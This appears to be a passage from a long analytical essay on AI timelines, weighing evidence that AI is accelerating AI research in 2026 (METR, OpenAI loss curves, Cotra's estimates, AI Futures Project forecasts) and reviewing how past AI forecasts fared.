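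The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more serious alternative in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024. The best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems step by step through reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful answers. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because the AI systems of 2024 were not good enough.

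This would also explain why adding other developers' models reduces the acceleration to 1.4, since progress in some of those models had already sped up during METR's baseline period. However, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought that AI was the main cause of the current pace. METR agrees that the acceleration had other causes at first, so it and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about what has kept progress fast since. Most of the evidence that could settle this is redacted.

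### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The developer takes the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

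OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He thinks most advances in AI come from training better predictors. The table uses loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct continuation, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

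| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to the middle of OpenAI's range would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

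The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw therefore thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up by fixing its pretraining, applying two years of ordinary human research, and then using computing power it had not been able to use well before.

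The published figures give some support to this view. Loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the model that scored 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average. That is still a striking increase, but a company clearing a backlog could produce it without much help from AI.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact.

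Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The opposite mismatch appeared at OpenAI in 2026, when loss fell much faster but broader capability indices stayed on trend. METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until someone explains the mismatch, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that capability gains at OpenAI are accelerating.

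### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

| What speeds up | Added assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR is right, and AI is the main cause | 2 times |
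| Software progress | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2 to 3 times |
| Research labour, at first | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour, today | Months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas | about 10 times |

The first step follows from the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. If software used to supply half of the growth in effective compute and the other half hasn't changed, software gains must grow three times as fast for total growth to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software used to supply two-thirds, they must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

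Since experiments need computing power as well as labour, Cotra assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If only labour increases, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour.

The final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide an ever larger boost to keep progress at twice its former pace. Cotra estimates that the boost needed today is a factor of about ten, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff have informally reported a factor of about twelve.

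A tenfold boost in this sense has a larger effect than a tenfold increase in staff, because people on large teams get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

The calculation is mainly useful for showing how large the effect inside the company would have to be. It also magnifies errors in the starting estimate of overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers included, and software used to supply half of all progress, then software has sped up 1.8 times and labour about 3.2 times before the last adjustment. The staff's answer of twelve matches the result but supports it only modestly, since people at the same company tend to exaggerate in the same direction.

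Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that only labour increased. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and experimental compute 0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough check gives a similar answer, because if both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the extra software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

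METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out extra compute for experiments, because the experiments that lead to a model use separate computing power from the final training run. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts. If Tadepalli is right, the present pace is harder to sustain, because a company can't keep multiplying its experimental compute as cheaply as it can copy software.

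### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, far more than their August model had predicted. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

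| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
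| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The dates for the Epoch index depend on when AI began to speed up research. If AI had no effect before late 2025, all of the gain has come within a year, so the extrapolation is steeper and the date is July.

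Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, and it then reaches superintelligence in about a year. The February date comes from the full AI Futures Model, in which each advance in automation speeds up the next. The model gave later dates when the forecasters also constrained it so that AI sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026.

After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

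The six methods agree to within about eighteen months, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate, and most of the rest use data from Anthropic about its own staff and software. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3, the bottom of the range that would not surprise METR, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range Greenblatt had expected, so there would be little reason to move the date.

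The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record to support a scheme in which each company would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models better. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies limited in this way could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. If such a scheme delayed AI past 2027, the forecast would not have been tested.

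### When acceleration compounds

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not guarantee a singularity soon afterwards. Progress could keep accelerating, or it could get a large boost that then wears off. Davidson thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even with computing power held fixed.

Three numbers decide the answer. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the quality of its software rises by 1%. The amount of useful research labour then rises by *s*%, since better AI does more and better work. Each 1% of extra labour raises the pace of progress by *w*%, where *w* is below 1 if experiments also need more computing power. Meanwhile, ideas have become harder to find, which lowers the pace by *b*%. For small changes, the net effect on the growth rate is

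*a* = *s* × *w* − *b*

This is the exponent in the equation for hyperbolic growth. If *a* is positive, the gain from extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *a* is negative, each doubling takes longer and the boost fades. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes six months:

| Exponent *a* | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
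|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years | 4 times as fast |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | the same |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 10 years | a quarter as fast |

A thousandfold improvement therefore takes three years or ten, depending on a modest difference in *a*. The 90% interval that Li and colleagues used for *a* includes every value in the table. Their estimates made an explosion more likely than a fading boost, but a fading boost was well within the margin of error.

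Early measurements would hardly help, because the second doubling takes less than two months longer in the bottom row than in the top row, and METR's estimate of the present pace is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

A fixed supply of computing power can be enough to change the sign of *a*. If *s* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, then *a* is 0.2 when research depends only on labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and a fixed supply of experimental compute, *a* becomes 0.55 − 0.8, or −0.25, and progress in the same research programme slows instead of accelerating.

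Davidson has considered what METR's findings imply for each part of the loop. Labour seems to respond to better AI much more strongly than he had thought, which raises *s*. The evidence on *w* is less clear. A doubling of overall progress from extra labour contradicts economists who thought a shortage of experimental compute would prevent such a speed-up, but the shortage could still become serious later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case software progress would slow without more computing power. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

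Part of the speed-up may have come from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which would lower *b*. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to attribute more of it to easier research, which also makes an explosion more likely. That inference seems hasty, because one productive new area can make research easier for a year or two without changing how fast ideas run out in the long term.

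Extending the current trend is also risky because some of today's acceleration comes from AI taking over tasks that people used to do. Once AI does all of them, that source of growth is gone, and further acceleration depends on whether *a* is positive. Data from before full automation can show that it is approaching, but they are a poor guide to what happens afterward.

### The case for a temporary boost

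Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement will probably bring a temporary acceleration rather than an explosion. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, four months before METR's assessment, he said that much depends on how AI research advances. If it advances mostly by making small changes and keeping the ones that help, which Ord calls hill climbing, current models may be able to do it, and progress could be explosive. If it depends on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence out of networks of simple units, AI systems have not yet shown that they can produce them.

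If AI could only make incremental improvements, it would use up the ones within its reach, so *b* in the formula would rise until somebody had a new idea.

Ord also suspects that AI systems are less capable than they seem, because developers train them to give answers that users find convincing. He expects at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation, along with others that a non-specialist would miss. A researcher who delegates a four-hour task also misses what they would have learned by doing it, so measured productivity can rise while the researcher's understanding grows more slowly.

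Anthropic replies in *When AI builds itself* that these rare ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that even if people always had to choose the direction, each person could steer far more work than before. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also published evidence that bears on Ord's distinction.

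The evidence for hill climbing is strong. Before releasing a model, Anthropic asks it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In another experiment, groups of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

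Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed AI models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than researchers, though the rise from 51% suggests improvement. Anthropic accepts that scaling might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would stall until someone had a new idea, but it thinks this is unlikely.

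OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once pretraining loss reached about 0.76, and OpenAI thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related. But he distinguishes proving or disproving a given statement from deciding which questions are interesting, or from founding a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

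The comparison has grown stronger since then. By November, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which makes it hard to argue that AI can only do routine research. But testing a new training method takes computing power, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. The success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can produce ideas quickly, but much weaker evidence of how fast a company could test them.

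Even a successful intelligence explosion inside a data centre might take a long time to change the world outside. Ord compares the resulting AI to an exceptionally bright graduate, who is the best applicant for any entry-level job but lacks the experience and relationships that senior work requires. He thinks acquiring those could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

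## How past forecasts have turned out

It is too early to score forecasts for 2030 or 2047, but people have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed, as has von Foerster's November 2026 date for an infinite population. Forecasters have also made many predictions about what AI would do within one to four years. The two records seem to conflict, because the old dates that failed were too early, while forecasters making recent short-range predictions have mostly underestimated AI.

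### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 on and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used these 95 to test how well people can predict when such AI will arrive.

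The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer of a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a weaker kind of AI or only for superintelligence, he kept that date, since the list had about as many of each. Phrases like "within thirty years" required some judgement, because they could describe a range or a deadline.

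Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions. That supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, though nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. The data did not support another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

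Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012. The waits they predicted were similar to those in the other predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer predictions shared the old biases. The comparison is weaker than it seems because a prediction made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 42 years ahead. The failures therefore can't show whether people who expected a longer wait were right.

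A mistake produced the most striking finding in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) explains that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column called "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert intuition rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and three other people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala confirmed the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). Katja Grace had been able to find it because the data were public.

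Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. AGI researchers predicted that AGI was 10 to 25 years away 54% of the time, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but the clustering remained after the correction, and the differences suggest that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a closely related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

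AI researchers have not always been too optimistic. In a 1973 survey that Muehlhauser describes, almost all the computer scientists expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, and they were right. He suspects that people who have no real idea when such machines will arrive pick a date 10 to 50 years away, because a sooner date seems to need a visible path to them and a later one seems overconfident.

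Armstrong and Sotala also argue, independently of the spreadsheet, that such forecasts should be poor. Research on expert judgement finds that people become skilled at tasks that are repeated, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain can check hundreds of forecasts a year, while someone who forecasts the date of human-level AI may check only one in a lifetime. Of ten conditions that favour good expert judgement, Armstrong and Sotala found only one that clearly applied to AI timelines, which was that people expect some errors.

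They also distinguished progress that needs hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Publishers can estimate when a video game will be finished, and though they often miss the date, they are rarely absurdly late. Mathematicians have seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, because they know that nobody can schedule an insight. Forecasters who extend a computing trend to human-level AI assume that it needs only hard work, and many of them never argued for that assumption.

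They advised breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that resolve soon. Forecasters have since done a lot of this.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual result of 50.3%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and AI reached about 68%.

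Both results were far outside the range the forecasters thought likely. AI also did somewhat better than expected on a video test, but somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool it. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH even by 2025. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast. They gave about a three in four chance that AI would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

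The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier. The forecasters' real mistake was giving almost no probability to a sudden jump.

The forecasters learned the results within a year, however, and some of them improved. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the new MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus community did a little better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result badly. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but the results are consistent with the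 idea that feedback helps.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together superforecasters and subject experts, gives a broader record. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The participants had given these probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
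|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four outcomes favour the experts' AI forecasts over the superforecasters', though both groups underestimated progress. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but this assumes that the outcomes were independent. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four, so the strength of the evidence is closer to that of one or two questions.

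The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

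However, individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which made the rules hard to beat. The result matches an older review of technology forecasts that Muehlhauser cites, in which trend analysis usually did better than expert judgement.

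### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

For a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
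|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

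The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021, though some forecasters had a head start because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% before the survey closed. The revenue forecasts were wrong by nearly a factor of two, even though the forecasters were unusually confident in AI. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have brought it to at most about $19 billion from the correct starting figure.

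In mid-January, Cotra, who came third in that survey, expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. It may never be possible to score either forecast precisely, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also describes one model after another exceeding the forecaster's expectations.

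Her other forecasts covered ten concrete achievements. She gave five an 80% chance of happening by December and the other five a 20% chance. She checked them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably also make a simple visual novel, one of the tasks she had called likely.

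She had given only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a leading journal. AI had also proved enough new theorems to meet the spirit of that forecast, although people doubted that it could explain the work well enough. It was nowhere near organising a wedding, and she could not find a clear case of it organising a child's birthday party.

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still have been sound. If they were, about five of the ten achievements should happen by the end of the year (five times 80% plus five times 20%). By mid-August, two clearly had, a third probably had, and a fourth arguably had. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

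These forecasts most often underestimated AI on tasks whose answers are easy to check, above all in mathematics. They were about right or too optimistic about robustness, practical organisation and how much the public would care. Revenue was an exception to this pattern, since it depends on AI being useful to somebody but still grew much faster than expected.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave figures for each stage of its scenario so that its longer forecast could be checked along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared those figures with events. A measure scores 1 if it is moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if half as fast.

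Overall, the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the method. Some of the later increase may have occurred because they had stopped scoring older predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 that had turned out too high.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027. At 65% of its pace, those 21 months become 32, so events set in January 2027 would happen in late 2027, and the takeoff would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more realistic because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

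The individual predictions varied in accuracy, though. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but SWE-Bench scores had been well behind the forecast in the middle of the year. METR's time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast and 0.66 times that of another, because the forecast's original curve contained an error. The "China Wakes Up" chapter, set in mid-2026, had mostly not come true by August.

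The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research and programming was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This criticism is strong because that speed-up drives the scenario's takeoff. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

The item that had been furthest behind the scenario then moved ahead of it. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Such a large swing within nine months suggests that they could barely measure this speedup, on which the scenario most depends.

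### Eight years of changing medians

The same forecasters have kept an unusually open record of their own timelines. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts about a year and a half, because the AI Futures Project moved its medians earlier by that much in April 2026.

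| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. For example, the date listed for Kokotajlo's 2018 view is a guess based on the 30% chance he then gave to human-level AI by 2040.

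Lifland's first date was late partly because he thought people who work on AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. He moved his median to about 2050 in July 2022 because he and other forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In 2025 both Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates later. Lifland was responding to errors in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

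Several newspapers exaggerated how far the forecast had moved. They compared 2027, previously the group's most likely year, with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was already 2028 in April 2025, so it had moved by only two to three years.

By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again, and in November the forecasters gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For forecasters at the upper end of that range, the median date is now earlier than when *AI 2027* came out.

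They also admitted that the latest evidence had badly surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's numbers, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, they concluded that it was doing so. They looked for the flaw in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

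An estimate this surprising could mean that the model was wrong, that the estimate is too high, or some of both. Suppose METR was 60% likely to report such a speed-up if it was real, and 10% likely if it was not. Someone who had thought the speed-up 4% likely should then raise that to 20%, and someone who had thought it 15% likely, because they didn't fully trust the model, should raise it to about 50%. The report was a good reason to move the dates earlier, but treating 1.7 as settled would mean almost ignoring what the forecasters had believed in August.

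### When changing a date is a bad sign

Changing a forecast is no fault in itself, since new evidence ought to change it. But forecasters should not be able to tell in advance which way their probability for a fixed date will move. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 30% chance today, and expects to say 50% next year, already has reason to say 50% now. In symbols, if *p* is today's probability and *p*′ is next year's, then

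*p* = E[*p*′]

where E is the average over everything the forecaster might learn in between. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news, while regular reversals suggest overreaction.

The rule does not apply to the median date. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, so that the median wait is 20 years. If ten years pass without AGI, the median wait is still 20 years, and the median date has slipped by ten. The chance of AGI by the original date has meanwhile fallen from 50% to 29%. That fall is balanced by the 29% of cases in which AGI arrived during the ten years and the chance rose to 100%:

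0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29% ≈ 50%

A well-calibrated forecaster could have said "twenty years away" throughout the past sixty years. If that phrase means a 50% chance of arrival within twenty years, the chance of waiting sixty years is one in eight, which is unlucky but hardly proof of incompetence. The slippage of one year per year that Muehlhauser noticed is therefore weaker evidence against AI forecasters than the joke about it suggests.

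Forecasts that move earlier need more explanation than those that move later, because the passing of time alone pushes dates later. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that it was once speculative to expect human-level AI within two decades. By April 2025, the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years. Forethought's example of a typical "long" timeline is that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

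Her observation fits prominent people in the debate better than it fits researchers in general, who in a 2023 survey still put the automation of every occupation at 2116. But the shift is real, and estimates for 2036 show it clearly. According to Toner's essay, somebody wrote 8,500 words in 2016 to defend a chance of more than 10% for advanced AI by 2036. Lifland held roughly that view in 2021. He raised his probability for 2036 to about 20% in July 2022, and by January 2026 it was above 50%.

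A well-calibrated forecaster can make such a climb, but not often. If many such forecasters start at 10%, the event happens in 10% of their cases overall. It also happens in half of the cases where they reach 50%, so at most 20% of them can ever reach 50%. Lifland's climb alone would be mildly surprising. Many other people also shortened their timelines in those years, but that adds little to the surprise because they were all reacting to the same few developments, such as GPT-4.

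Every change Lifland made to his median forecast from 2021 to April 2025 moved it earlier, as did Kokotajlo's changes from 2018 to 2022. Forecasts from surveys of researchers and the Metaculus community also moved earlier in the early 2020s. Forecasters seem to have underreacted to new evidence, and a reader in 2021 could probably have improved on most published timelines by choosing an earlier date.

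The pattern has since broken. Both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so anyone who extended the 2025 trend would have guessed the wrong direction for 2026. Their forecasts since early 2025 have changed a lot but have not drifted steadily, and two reversals are too few to show that they overreact. The fact that timelines used to shrink is not by itself a good reason to move today's dates even earlier.

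### From next year's scores to distant dates

People who forecast AI well over one year so far don't agree about the long run. If they did, their dates would deserve extra weight. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected this later.

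Epoch AI explains why this is possible. Lifland and Erdil could expect the same benchmark scores next year and still give dates for AGI more than a decade apart, because they disagree about how much those scores matter. The time until AGI depends on how much progress is still needed as well as on its pace. Short-range forecasts test only the pace, so even years of accurate benchmark forecasts would not reduce errors in estimating how much progress is needed. If a forecaster expects AGI in ten years, a 20% error in the pace changes that to roughly 8 or 12 years, while a threefold error in the amount of progress needed changes it to about 3 or 30.

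Past underestimates of AI are therefore better evidence for high scores on next year's tests than for an early singularity. They matter most when the milestone is close and resembles what the tests measure. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is such a milestone, so the August model's failure to predict what happened in November is directly relevant to that forecast. The forecast will prove right or wrong within about thirteen months.

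Evidence over longer periods is still scarce. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that AI able to match the typical worker in 95% of occupations would not exist within ten years. He was right, but his definition made the prediction fairly safe because many of those occupations involve physical work. The next questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament resolve in 2030, including the one about AGI, to which the experts gave a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%.

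## The arguments that the singularity has already happened or begun

All the forecasts so far put the singularity, or a milestone on the way to it, in the future. People have disputed this on four grounds: the singularity is over, it has started, AI has already reached human level, or the change is too gradual to have a date. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

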